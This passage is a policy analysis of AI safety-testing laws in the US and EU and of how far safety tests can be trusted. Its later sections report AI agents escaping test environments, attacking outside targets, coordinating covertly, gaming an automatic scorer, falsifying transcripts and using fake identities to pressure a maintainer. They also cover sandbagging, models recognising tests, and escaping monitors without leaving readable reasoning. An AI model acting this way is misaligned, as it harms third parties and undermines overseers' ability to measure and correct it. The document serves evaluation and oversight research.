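In all three states, a company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Journalists, investors and employees can then ask why a test has disappeared. This puts some pressure on A, but almost none on B, which has no clear promise to withdraw. SB 53 had been in force for nearly eight weeks when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, and it did not prevent the change. This suggests that scrutiny alone may not stop a company from dropping a promise it no longer wants to keep. The episode is not evidence that the law itself led a company to promise less, because Anthropic gave other reasons.

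A developer could also keep its legal framework short and describe its more ambitious plans in a blog post. California's ban on misleading statements would help if the post falsely claimed that the company had run tests. It would be much harder to use against a company that had sincerely planned a test and then changed its mind.

A larger gap is that none of the three state laws makes a company wait before it applies a revised framework. Company A could arguably see the 25-point result, delete its threshold and release the model the next day. It would have to summarise the result in the report that accompanied the model, and explain the deletion within 30 days. The public might then learn what had happened, but the model would already be in use.

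Legislators could close this gap by holding each model to the rules in force when its testing begins. A could still delete its threshold, but the change would apply only to its next model. Legislators could also require 90 days' notice of any change that removes a test or raises a threshold, which would give critics time to respond. Forbidding companies ever to weaken a framework would be riskier, because it would lock in tests that turned out to be useless, and a cautious lawyer would advise a company to promise as little as possible at the start.

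Limits on revision would protect A's promises but would not improve B's. To improve B's, the law has to set minimum contents for frameworks. The existing lists of subjects help a little, since a framework that omits model security or internal use does not comply. But the lists do not ensure that the answers are good or that readers can compare them. If A reports that its model raised novices' success rate by 25 points, and B reports that its model scored 80% on B's own quiz, readers cannot tell which model is more dangerous. Illinois requires large developers to publish their summaries in a machine-readable format. This makes the results easier to collect, but readers still cannot compare them if the companies ran different tests.

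Lawmakers have begun looking for ways to set higher minimums. In the U.S. Congress, the July text of the FRONTIER Act would give a proposed Under Secretary for AI Security 180 days to issue minimum requirements for frameworks. A bill introduced in May (New York State Senate, 2026) would require New York's new AI office to do the same by July 2028, with standards meant to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". If the regulations demanded something more precise than "appropriate testing", B could no longer rely on that phrase.

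## Laws that require more than companies have promised

A law can require tests that a company has never promised, as the European Union's AI Act already does. Article 55 of the Act applies to companies that put the most capable general-purpose models on the European market, whether or not they have signed a pledge or published a framework. According to CSIS's summary, these companies must evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks they pose, report serious incidents, and protect the models against cyberattacks.

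### What Europe requires

The Act requires a company to evaluate its model using standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, including attempts to make the model misbehave. It does not specify particular tests or set a passing score.

Even so, Article 55 requires more than the American state laws do. Developer B in the earlier example could promise "appropriate testing", run a short quiz and probably comply with California's law. Under Article 55, European officials could compare the quiz with the best available methods and find it inadequate, whatever B had written in its framework.

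The details are in the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, which companies can choose to sign. According to CSIS, signatories must use outside evaluators unless their model is similar to another that is already considered safe enough, or they cannot find suitable experts. Industry complained that even this requirement went beyond the Act. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who chaired the Code's working group on reducing technical risks, answered that companies should not "grade their own homework". The second exception could apply often, because few people are qualified to test for the newest dangers.

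A company that does not sign the Code still has all the duties in Article 55. Signatories can rely on the Code to show that they comply, while other companies must show the European Commission that they comply in another adequate way. Meta declined to sign in July 2025. A company in its position could argue that a rigorous internal evaluation is enough, since the Act itself does not require an outside one.

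None of this amounts to a licence, because a company can complete every required step on its own. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model has reached, or will reach, the Act's computing threshold, but it doesn't have to wait for a reply before selling the model. Officials therefore cannot delay a release by failing to act.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, obtain access to a model and evaluate it, order a company to correct problems, and impose fines, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

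The EU's maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The 3% limit applies to companies with turnover above €500 million, so one with €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. By contrast, California's maximum is $1 million per violation for a company of any size.

The AI Office has few people to use these powers. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). On 24 August, the Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler interprets the requests as a sign of active enforcement.

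On 11 September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said it was "high time" for AI companies to get their models under control. He added that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*) notes that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall over specific incidents before.

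Only a finding that a company's tests were inadequate, which goes well beyond a request for information, would show how much Article 55 adds to what the leading companies already do. It may add little for the most careful of them and adds more for a company with a vague framework or none. Oxford researchers cited by CSIS found that the leading companies' own frameworks closely matched the Code.

### Minimum standards in the American drafts

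The first serious attempt to set a US federal standard was the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June 2026. Under the draft, a government-licensed verifier would judge whether each large developer's safety practices achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The verifier would apply the same test to every large developer, regardless of what the developer had promised. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office defines a large developer as one with more than $500 million in revenue.

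The Commerce Secretary could also have set minimum quality standards and updated key definitions by regulation, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act (discussion draft)* (2026). Bullock considers this power a major improvement on the state laws. His example is xAI, which complies with California's law by publishing a framework that describes its practices only briefly and generally. California cannot realistically demand more, but a federal regulation could.

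The draft was much less clear about what would happen if a verifier judged a developer's safeguards inadequate. A developer could be fined for failing to hire a verifier or for withholding records. But Bullock points out that a developer that hired a verifier and handed over its records might not have to act on the verifier's recommendations. In that case, the standard would constrain how the verifier judges the safeguards more than what the developer does about them.

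ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues more broadly that no existing law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to deal adequately with the risks. This fairly describes the American state laws, but it is too strong if it includes Europe, where Article 55 requires companies to reduce systemic risks as well as measure them.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act would raise minimum testing requirements indirectly. Federal regulations could require large developers to include certain tests in their own frameworks, and the Act would require developers to follow those frameworks. Officials would have 180 days after enactment to issue the regulations, and developers would have a year to publish their frameworks.

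If the regulations came out on time, developers would have about six months to write frameworks that met them. With a delay of more than six months, developers would publish their first frameworks before the regulations set the minimum requirements.

These regulations could probably require every framework to include a controlled study of whether the model helps novices make a pathogen, and to state in advance which result would be too dangerous. A regulation that set the limit itself, at, say, 10 percentage points, would be easier to challenge in court. The bill in the U.S. Congress refers to risk thresholds "utilized by such developer", which suggests that developers choose them. Since the Supreme Court's decision in Loper Bright (2024), federal judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. If Congress wants officials to set the limits, it would be safer to write that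 into the law.

The FRONTIER Act's definition of acceptable risk, which compares a model's expected benefits with its catastrophic risk, has a surprising consequence. If B is the value of the benefits, H the harm a disaster would cause and p its probability, a model passes when:

p × H < B

Suppose a model would bring $50 billion of benefits and a disaster would cost $1 trillion. The model would pass if the chance of disaster were below 5%. A model with benefits of $1 billion would pass only if the chance were below 0.1%. The rule allows the most valuable models to be the most dangerous. A fixed limit on risk would avoid this, although officials would have to defend the number they chose.

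These ideas have made slow progress in Congress. In mid-September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Of the December proposals, the draft SAFE AI Act includes binding federal safety standards, but Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act does not.

### Free speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits what Congress can require. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that stop people from publishing something until an official approves it. In Freedman v. Maryland (1965), the Supreme Court ruled that a state could review films before their release only if the censor decided quickly, carried the burden of proof, and either approved the film or went to court.

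A licensing law for AI would face similar conditions if releasing a model counted as speech, which is unclear. In the 1990s, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required a licence to publish encryption software. A federal appeals panel ruled in his favour in 1999 because programmers use source code to express ideas to one another, though the court later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case. This argument is weaker for model weights, because nobody can read ideas in a trillion numbers. A developer might have more success arguing that a model's answers are speech, or that the public has a right to receive them.

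A testing duty with a deadline largely avoids prior restraint, because the developer can release its model without approval. However, a duty to publish the results is a form of compelled speech. In Zauderer (1985), the Supreme Court gave the government fairly wide freedom to make businesses disclose uncontroversial facts about what they sell. In X Corp. v. Bonta (2024), a federal appeals court found that part of a California law was probably unconstitutional. That part required social media companies to report how they defined and handled hate speech, extremism and other disputed categories.

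These cases suggest that a law is more likely to fail in court if it requires companies to give an opinion, such as whether a model endangers society, than if it requires them to report a measurement, such as a rise in novices' success rate from 20% to 50%. An American law that made companies report how well a model could change voters' minds would also be easier to challenge in court than one about nerve agents, which may be a reason for Congress not to copy the longer European list of risks.

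### Trade secrets

Trade secrets limit what a government can publish much more than what it can test. In Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984), a pesticide maker challenged a law that let federal officials disclose data it had submitted. The Supreme Court held that the data were property. Disclosure could entitle the company to compensation if the law promised confidentiality when the company submitted the data, but not if the law warned at that time that officials might disclose them. An AI law should therefore specify from the start which results will become public.

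The July FRONTIER Act lets a developer remove trade secrets and security details from what it publishes, but the developer must describe the kind of information removed, justify the removal, and give the Under Secretary the full version. A developer can also require auditors to read sensitive documents on its premises and forbid them to take copies.

Secrecy weakens a testing requirement more than it weakens a licensing system. A licensing official can block a release because of a confidential test result. Without licensing, the developer decides whether to release, and the law often relies on customers, journalists and investors to press it to act responsibly. They can't do that if important results are left out of the published report.

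### Changing the tests

A company can replace a useless test quickly, but a federal agency usually has to publish a proposed rule, invite comments, respond to them and explain its final decision, which opponents can then challenge in court. The FRONTIER Act would apply this rulemaking procedure to all its regulations and require the Under Secretary to review the minimum requirements every year. That may still be too slow, because new models can arrive within months.

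Officials who grant licences can ask the next applicant for a new test without changing a general rule, but this also makes it easier to treat companies unequally. A testing law can get some of the same flexibility by specifying what developers must measure and letting the method change. For example, it might require every developer to measure how much its model helps novices make a pathogen, and let CAISI update its advice on how to do so. Europe's reference to the state of the art works similarly. However, under this approach a developer cannot be sure its test is good enough until officials have examined it.

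### Federal law and the states

Both House proposals would restrict, or preempt, state laws in return for federal rules. The Great American AI Act would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development of" any AI model for three years. Its requirements on frameworks and verifiers would also have expired after three years, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

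The sponsors intended to replace the California, New York and Illinois framework laws with similar federal duties. But their draft would also have displaced California's requirement to publish summaries of training data, so small developers would no longer have had to publish them. It would have preserved ordinary lawsuits over harm and state laws on how people use AI.

Bullock thinks the bill would have displaced more state law than its sponsors suggested. He expects courts to consider a state law's effects as well as its wording. In National Meat Association v. Harris, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only federal law could do. By the same reasoning, courts might strike down a state law about chatbots if companies could comply only by changing how they trained their models. Bullock is even more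 concerned about the laws the bill would have stopped states from passing from 2027 to 2029, as the risks became clearer.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act is narrower, covering only disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside assessments, and incident reports, but it has no expiry date. States could not require developers to obtain a licence or other approval before release, or to give outside testers access to a model. Read literally, the text would still let a state order developers to run a particular test themselves, as long as they did not have to report the result, but such a duty would be almost impossible to enforce.

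Preemption therefore affects how strict a federal testing law is. A weak federal minimum does little harm if states can add to it, but under these proposals it would also be close to the maximum. ARI argues that Congress should displace state laws only after adopting a strong federal system, and only on the exact subjects that system covers. Bullock would accept trading state rules on catastrophic risk directly for stronger federal ones.

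### Three companies under the FRONTIER Act

The July text sorts developers into three groups. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer, which must publish a report with each new model and report serious incidents. Two further groups depend on money:

- A large frontier developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending. It must also publish a framework and undergo a yearly compliance audit.
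- A very large frontier developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. It must also have a licensed verifier assess whether its safeguards are adequate.

Both financial tests cover the previous 36 months and include affiliated companies. Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, defended these groupings, saying "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way", according to Ripon Advance.

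Consider three invented companies called Alder, Birch and Cedar. All three have models that do equally well on tests of dangerous abilities.

| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations used in training | 3 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^25 |
| Revenue over 36 months | $3 billion | $6 billion | $800 million |
| AI spending over 36 months | $12 billion | $11 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Group under the FRONTIER Act | Large | Very large | Not covered |
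| Report with each model | Yes | Yes | No |
| Framework and compliance audit | Yes | Yes | No |
| Assessment of whether safeguards are adequate | No | Yes | No |
| Duty to evaluate under the EU AI Act, if sold in Europe | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Alder spends more than Birch and uses more computing power, yet it avoids the strictest requirement because its revenue is lower. This is hard to justify as a safety rule, because a company can build a dangerous model before it finds many customers and can pay for the computers with investors' money. The revenue condition makes more sense as a way to protect companies that can't afford an assessment, but a company that spends $12 billion can afford one. Under the June draft, which required only $500 million in revenue, Alder would probably have needed a verifier.

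The gap may not last long. Suppose Alder earned $0.3 billion in the first year, $0.7 billion in the second and $2 billion in the third, and will earn $4 billion in the fourth. Each month of the fourth year would add about $333 million to the 36-month total and remove $25 million, so the total would pass $5 billion after seven months. Alder would then have at least 90 days to hire a verifier, and it could easily release a new model in that time.

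Cedar meets both financial conditions for a large developer, but its model falls below the computing threshold, so the bill does not require it to test the model or even tell the government about it. The Under Secretary could not fix this by regulation, because the July text lets officials raise the thresholds but not lower them. That is odd, since the text also directs officials to consider more efficient training methods, which are a reason to lower the computing threshold.

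### Computing power, spending or capability

Cedar's position will become more common if training keeps getting more efficient. Between 2012 and 2019, the computing power needed to reach a given result in image recognition halved about every 16 months. If the same rate applied to frontier models, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 2.5 × 10^25 in two years and eight months. Any company could then reach it without coming near the American threshold.

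Europe's lower threshold of 10^25 operations already covers many more models. CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI had identified about 15 models between 10^25 and 10^26 operations and three above 10^26 (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5). Mythos, which had alarmed the White House the month before, was not among the three. It may still have exceeded 10^26, since Epoch can only estimate figures that companies do not publish. A regulator therefore needs developers to report their own figures.

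Lawmakers have tried other ways to cover companies like Cedar. An early version of New York's law covered smaller models trained on the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation. CSIS points out that a company could have escaped that rule by using a different technique, and New York later dropped it. A Michigan bill would instead apply to a developer that spent over $5 million on computing for one model and over $100 million on all its models in the previous year. This could cover a cheap model that came out of expensive experiments, but not one from a company that spent little throughout.

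A threshold based on capability would be the most logical choice, because the law is concerned with dangerous abilities. It would cover Cedar as soon as its model could do what Alder's and Birch's can. But somebody has to test a model to find out whether the law requires it to be tested. If only models with known dangerous abilities had to be tested, a developer could avoid the duty by not looking for them. Companies and officials would also disagree about borderline results, whereas they can usually agree on how many operations a training run used.

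The two approaches work better together. A law could require a short set of standard tests at a low computing threshold, perhaps Europe's 10^25, and the full programme if the results suggested a dangerous ability. Cedar would then face a few days of work if its model proved harmless and the same duties as Birch if it did not. Officials would also need the power to add individual models below the threshold, as the EU AI Office can, because some small models will be dangerous. A California proposal would have let the state's attorney general recommend adding such developers, but each addition would have required a new law. Spending is a much better guide to who can afford expensive outside assessments than to whose models are dangerous.

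### Which harms, and how often to test

The FRONTIER Act defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. A model that helped criminals steal $10,000 from each of a million people would cause $10 billion in losses, but a developer could argue that these were a million separate incidents. The definition also excludes risks from information that is already available in similar form from a source other than an AI model.

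A narrow list lets testers concentrate on the worst dangers, which is important because experts are scarce. But testers may overlook harms that build up gradually. Europe's longer list makes this less likely but gives developers more to test.

Tests also go out of date when a developer changes its model. The July bill requires a new report after a "substantial modification", which it defines as a significant change in how a model is deployed that makes a new risk assessment necessary. The definition is almost circular, because a developer has to know whether a change is risky before it knows whether it must assess the risk. The bill gives the Under Secretary 180 days to write clearer criteria.

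Those criteria should compare each version with the last fully tested one. Suppose a developer releases ten updates, and each raises novices' success rate in making a pathogen by three percentage points. No single update looks significant, but together they raise the rate by 30 points.

### Use inside the company

A testing duty that begins at public release can start too late. In July 2026, two OpenAI models got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped write the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned about the break-in from a company blog post.

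The July FRONTIER Act covers internal deployment in three ways. A large developer's framework must explain how it decides whether to use a model internally. The developer must also send the Under Secretary a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. The verifier must also assess these risks for very large developers.

None of these measures requires a test before internal use begins. If a developer started using a new model internally the day after sending its summary, officials might not hear about it for three months. By then, the model could have written much of the code for its successor. The draft SAFE AI Act would close this gap by requiring government tests before internal deployment. That would make a deadline for finishing the tests even more important, because a late test would delay the company's research as well as its sales.

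### Open-weight and foreign models

Under the July bill, publishing a model's weights counts as a substantial modification, so a developer that had previously kept them private would have to publish a new report, but could do so at the same time as the weights. If a reader found a serious mistake in the assessment an hour later, people would already have downloaded the model. A notice period before release would give outsiders a chance to object, without giving anyone a veto. Europe exempts some open models from part of its paperwork, but not from the testing duties in Article 55.

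The July bill applies to any developer "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", so a foreign company that sold access to its model in the United States would be covered. European law also covers foreign companies that supply the European market. Collecting a fine from a company with no American office or assets would be much harder, and a licensing law would have the same problem. Congress could forbid American cloud companies to host untested models, but the bill places its testing duties on developers and their verifiers, not on hosts.

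Americans could still download the weights and run them on their own machines. But the government does not need the developer's cooperation to find out how dangerous an open-weight model is, because CAISI can download the weights and test the model.

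## What a safety test can and cannot show

A duty to test can improve release decisions only if the results reasonably predict how a model will behave once people are using it. Tests are much better at showing that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. They also became harder to interpret in 2026, because newer models often recognise tests and leave less written evidence of how they reach their answers.

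### Finding an ability and ruling one out

One success shows that a model has an ability, such as taking over a simulated company network without help, however often it failed before. A failure could mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the testers worded the task badly, withheld a useful tool or gave up too soon.

Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for getting a model's best performance out of it. Even the number of attempts can change the result. If a model has a 2% chance of solving a task on each attempt, a tester who tries once will probably conclude that it can't do the task, but a tester or criminal who tries 100 times has an 87% chance of seeing it succeed at least once (1 − 0.98^100).

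What a model can do also depends on its scaffolding, the software that lets it search the web, run programs or work through a long task in steps. According to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, models with such tools are becoming more useful for parts of biological design. Developers and customers can improve the scaffolding after release without changing the model, so a test in March may understate what the same model can do in September.

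Customers can also fine-tune a model by training it further on their own data. If the weights are public, anyone can do this, and some people will use it to remove the model's refusals. Others will find uses the testers never thought of. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as summarised in Briefly's *Testing can't keep up with rapidly advancing AI systems*, found that testing before release increasingly failed to reflect how systems behaved afterwards.

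Testers can narrow the gap by giving the model every advantage. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* explains that the institute has tested models with open internet access and some of the developers' safety filters switched off, to find out the most the models can do. A report that testers found no dangerous ability means little unless it also states how many attempts they made, how long they worked, which tools the model had and which safeguards were on.

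### What 1,000 clean trials prove

Testers often want to know how frequently a model does something it should never do, such as giving real help with a nerve agent. Let p be the chance of this failure in a single trial. The chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, known as the 95% upper bound:

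(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 clean trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.3%. The true rate may be far lower, but the test cannot rule out 3,000 failures in a million uses. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million clean trials. At one minute per answer, a person would need 50,000 hours to check them, or about 25 years of full-time work. Software can check answers much faster, but then the result also depends on how many failures the software misses.

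The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, that they resemble real use, and that the testers recognise every failure. Testers can easily break the first assumption by accident. Suppose the 1,000 trials consist of ten requests, each repeated 100 times, and the model always treats the same request the same way. The testers have then tried only ten things, and the upper bound is about 26%.

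Attackers break the second assumption on purpose, because they search for a request that works and then share it, rather than sending a random sample. A low average failure rate is therefore reassuring about accidents in ordinary use, but much less so about deliberate misuse.

### How many dangerous models pass

A regulator also needs to know how likely a model that passed is to be dangerous. This depends on how common dangerous models are as well as on how good the test is. Suppose 10% of 1,000 models are dangerous, and a test catches 70% of the dangerous ones and clears 95% of the safe ones.

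| | Dangerous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 30 | 855 | 885 |
| Fail | 70 | 45 | 115 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

About 3.4% of the models that pass are dangerous (30 out of 885), compared with 10% of all the models tested. About 61% of those that fail are dangerous. A failed test is therefore a good reason to investigate a model, although 45 safe models fail too.

All three percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. To measure how many dangerous models a test catches, researchers would need a large collection of frontier models known to be dangerous. They can train smaller models with hidden faults and count how many the testers find, but a planted fault may be easier or harder to find than one that arises by itself. The example also treats danger as a yes-or-no property, when it usually depends on who has access and which safeguards are on.

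A second test helps only if it catches dangerous models that the first one missed. If it is as accurate as the first and its errors are unrelated, nine dangerous models pass both tests, making up 1.1% of all models that pass both. But if the 30 dangerous models that passed the first test did so because they recognise tests, they may all pass the second as well. The second test would then remove only safe models, and the dangerous share would rise slightly, to 3.6%.

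### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it by showing 12 models 746 records, some from tests and some from real use, and asking which were which. Given one record of each kind, the models would correctly pick out the test between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model tested did better than the same company's older ones.

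This shows what models can do when asked. It doesn't show that they consider unprompted whether they are being tested, or that they change their behaviour because of the answer. A model that did both could behave well only while it was being watched, or deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous abilities (sandbagging). It could also behave worse than usual because it had decided that nothing in the test was real.

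The evidence on whether models act differently when they recognise a test is mixed. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave 35 open-weight models the same harmful requests with different introductions. On average, the models complied with 18% of the plain requests, 13% when the introduction mentioned that a grader would assess the answer, and 12% when it described the situation as real. The lower compliance with a grader therefore does not by itself show that the models were behaving well for an examiner. Another change of wording raised one model's compliance by 30 percentage points.

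Nayan and colleagues also found that some models that seemed good at spotting tests were mostly spotting the format of test questions. When the researchers separated format from purpose, two of these models did no better than chance. The models in the study were much smaller than frontier models, so the results may not apply to frontier models. Wording is still a problem for any regulator comparing two companies' results, since the companies may have phrased their questions differently.

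Other researchers have found less to worry about. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Knecht and colleagues found that mentioning that they are being tested has little effect on what reasoning models do. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so this finding does not settle whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour.

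*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes how an outside evaluator declined to assess whether a frontier model was misaligned, because the model so often stated that it was being tested. That was an honest answer, and a testing law has to provide for it. If the law requires only that an evaluation take place, an inconclusive one could satisfy it.

A model that behaves differently under test undermines both calculations. A thousand clean trials would show how it behaves when it recognises a test, but would put no upper bound on its failure rate elsewhere. In the second example, if the share of dangerous models that the test catches fell from 70% to 20%, 8.6% of the models that passed would be dangerous. If the share fell to 5%, the test would flag safe and dangerous models equally often, so a pass would give no information about whether a model is dangerous.

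Testers can respond by making tests look more like real use, or by using records of real conversations. *A Calibrated Instrument* also describes work by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. By adjusting the model's internal activity, they got it to behave in a test as it did with real users. Testers can do this only if the developer gives them access to the model's internals, which many outside evaluators don't get.

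### Tests that reached real targets

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face began during an OpenAI evaluation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were communicating on a message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it into passing them.

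The evaluation was supposed to measure the agents' skill at cyberattacks, but if agents fool the scorer, a high score may reflect cheating instead. The records were not fully reliable either, because about 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined contained falsified output. The falsification was all small in scale, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes the examples as easy to notice. More skilful falsification would be harder to find, and testers usually rely on such records to work out what happened.

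The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and looked mainly at events between 7 and 13 July. Their agreement with the company did not cover how well its safeguards had worked. Their findings are good evidence about how the agents behaved that week, but they can't show how often other evaluations have gone wrong in the same way.

UK AISI had a similar experience later that month. It ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models, and in ten runs an agent acted against real people or organisations outside the test. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer rejected the code, and UK AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

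Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs where this happened, which is 21% of its 43 runs. That figure should not be treated as the rate at which the model attacks strangers, because the safeguards were off, some of the tasks contained errors, and nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. The runs were also not independent, since later agents used material an earlier one had left behind.

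It is also unclear what the model believed. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) repeated the situation in simulations and found that the model often reasoned, on poor grounds, that its targets were part of the test. But the model also attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model seems to think it is in a simulation. This is sensible, because a model that wrongly decides that real people are simulated is dangerous whatever its motives.

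Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Newer models did better in this scenario, but *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of being tested caused the improvement. A regulator who saw only the improved results could not tell which it was.

Evaluators can also be wrong about their own tests. The four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems happened during tests that the testers wrongly believed had no internet connection. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of these cases but missed a group of transcripts that contained the fourth. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a second search of about 481 million transcripts.

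These incidents have made the most realistic tests harder to justify. UK AISI now requires a specific reason for giving a model internet access during a test. This protects outsiders, but a test without access may reveal less about what a model would do online.

### Reasoning that testers cannot read

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. Testers read this text to find out why a model did something, and other AI models often read it to catch bad behaviour as it happens. Drawing on UK AISI's pre-release tests, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than they expected.

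The Chinese news site ifeng reports some of the institute's figures in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models were limited to problems that would take the student about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving particular things out of their written reasoning when instructed to, although they struggle to do this over very long texts. The institute did not measure how often they do this in ordinary use.

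In another experiment, the institute told models to try to escape a simulated closed environment while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest environment, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. But across all environments, it refused to try in 64% of runs. If it refused equally often in each environment, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs in the weakest one. The 45% figure is a better guide to the model's ability and the 16% figure to its overall behaviour, so a report that gave only one would be misleading.

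Developers may find it hard to reverse this trend. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that as models' basic training improves, they reason better without writing out their reasoning. Some later training can give them more control over what they write. OpenAI calls these two abilities imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but expects monitoring through written reasoning to get harder as models get more intelligent.

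### Which dangers testers can measure

Testers have usable methods for assessing cyberattack risks, chemical and biological risks, and the strength of safeguards. By the time of its first trends report, UK AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems in these and other areas. Methods for testing for loss of control and for AI that improves AI are much less developed.

| Danger | What testers can measure now | What is missing |
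|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Whether a model completes attacks on simulated networks | How well results predict success against defended systems |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Knowledge, and how much a model helps novices with harmless stand-in tasks | How much that help would add to a real attempt |
| Weak safeguards | How long experts need to get past them | Whether others will find a way that the experts missed |
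| Loss of control | Whether a model deceives or exceeds its instructions in staged situations | An agreed measure of how likely it is to do so in real use |
| AI that improves AI | How well a model performs research and programming tasks | An agreed measure of how much it speeds up research as a whole |

Even for cyberattacks and weapons, a usable testing method isn't necessarily an agreed one. Khan points out that OpenAI's blueprint would have CAISI develop the missing methods with the companies it would test. CAISI may need those companies' expertise, but they would also have an interest in tests their models could pass.

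Loss of control is hard to measure because it depends on a model's abilities, its tendencies and the opportunities it gets. In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) propose measuring how firmly a model holds to its preferences, how far it works without supervision, and how persistently it pursues a goal. They would measure these properties from the model's internal activity, which may be harder for the model to disguise than its answers. They also want the law to require such tests, but accept that researchers still have to show the measurements work.

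A test score can be a poor guide to how much a model speeds up AI research. Suppose programming takes up half of a research team's time, and a new model doubles the speed of programming. The whole project then takes 75% as long, so research becomes only a third faster. Even a model that programmed instantly would at most double the pace if the other half of the work took as long as before. Officials would need a measure that accounts for this to apply the draft SAFE AI Act's limits on capability growth consistently.

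A law can still require companies to test for both dangers now. But until there are agreed methods, each company will choose its own, and officials will find it easier to check that a company ran a test than to judge whether the test was any good.

### Using imperfect results

A test that misses some dangerous models can still be worth running. In the example above, it cut the share of dangerous models on the market from 10% to 3.4%, provided developers held back the models that failed. Test results also help developers fix their models. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, every system tested still had weaknesses in its safeguards. But between two generations of models, the time the institute's experts needed to find a general way around the safeguards rose roughly 40-fold, from minutes to several hours.

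These limits are a reason to be careful with a pass mark, because moving it reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Suppose officials made the mark stricter, so that the test caught 90% of dangerous models but cleared only 80% of safe ones. Only 1.4% of the models that passed would be dangerous, but 180 safe models would fail instead of 45. Better tests could reduce both kinds of error.

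A pass mark also gives developers a reason to prefer testers who don't look very hard, because a model passes if they find no dangerous ability. The law would have to set a minimum testing effort, including the number of attempts, the tools and the state of the safeguards. It would also be wise to treat good and bad results differently. A clear demonstration of a dangerous ability could trigger specific duties immediately, while a clean result could count only for the tested version and conditions, and expire when those changed.

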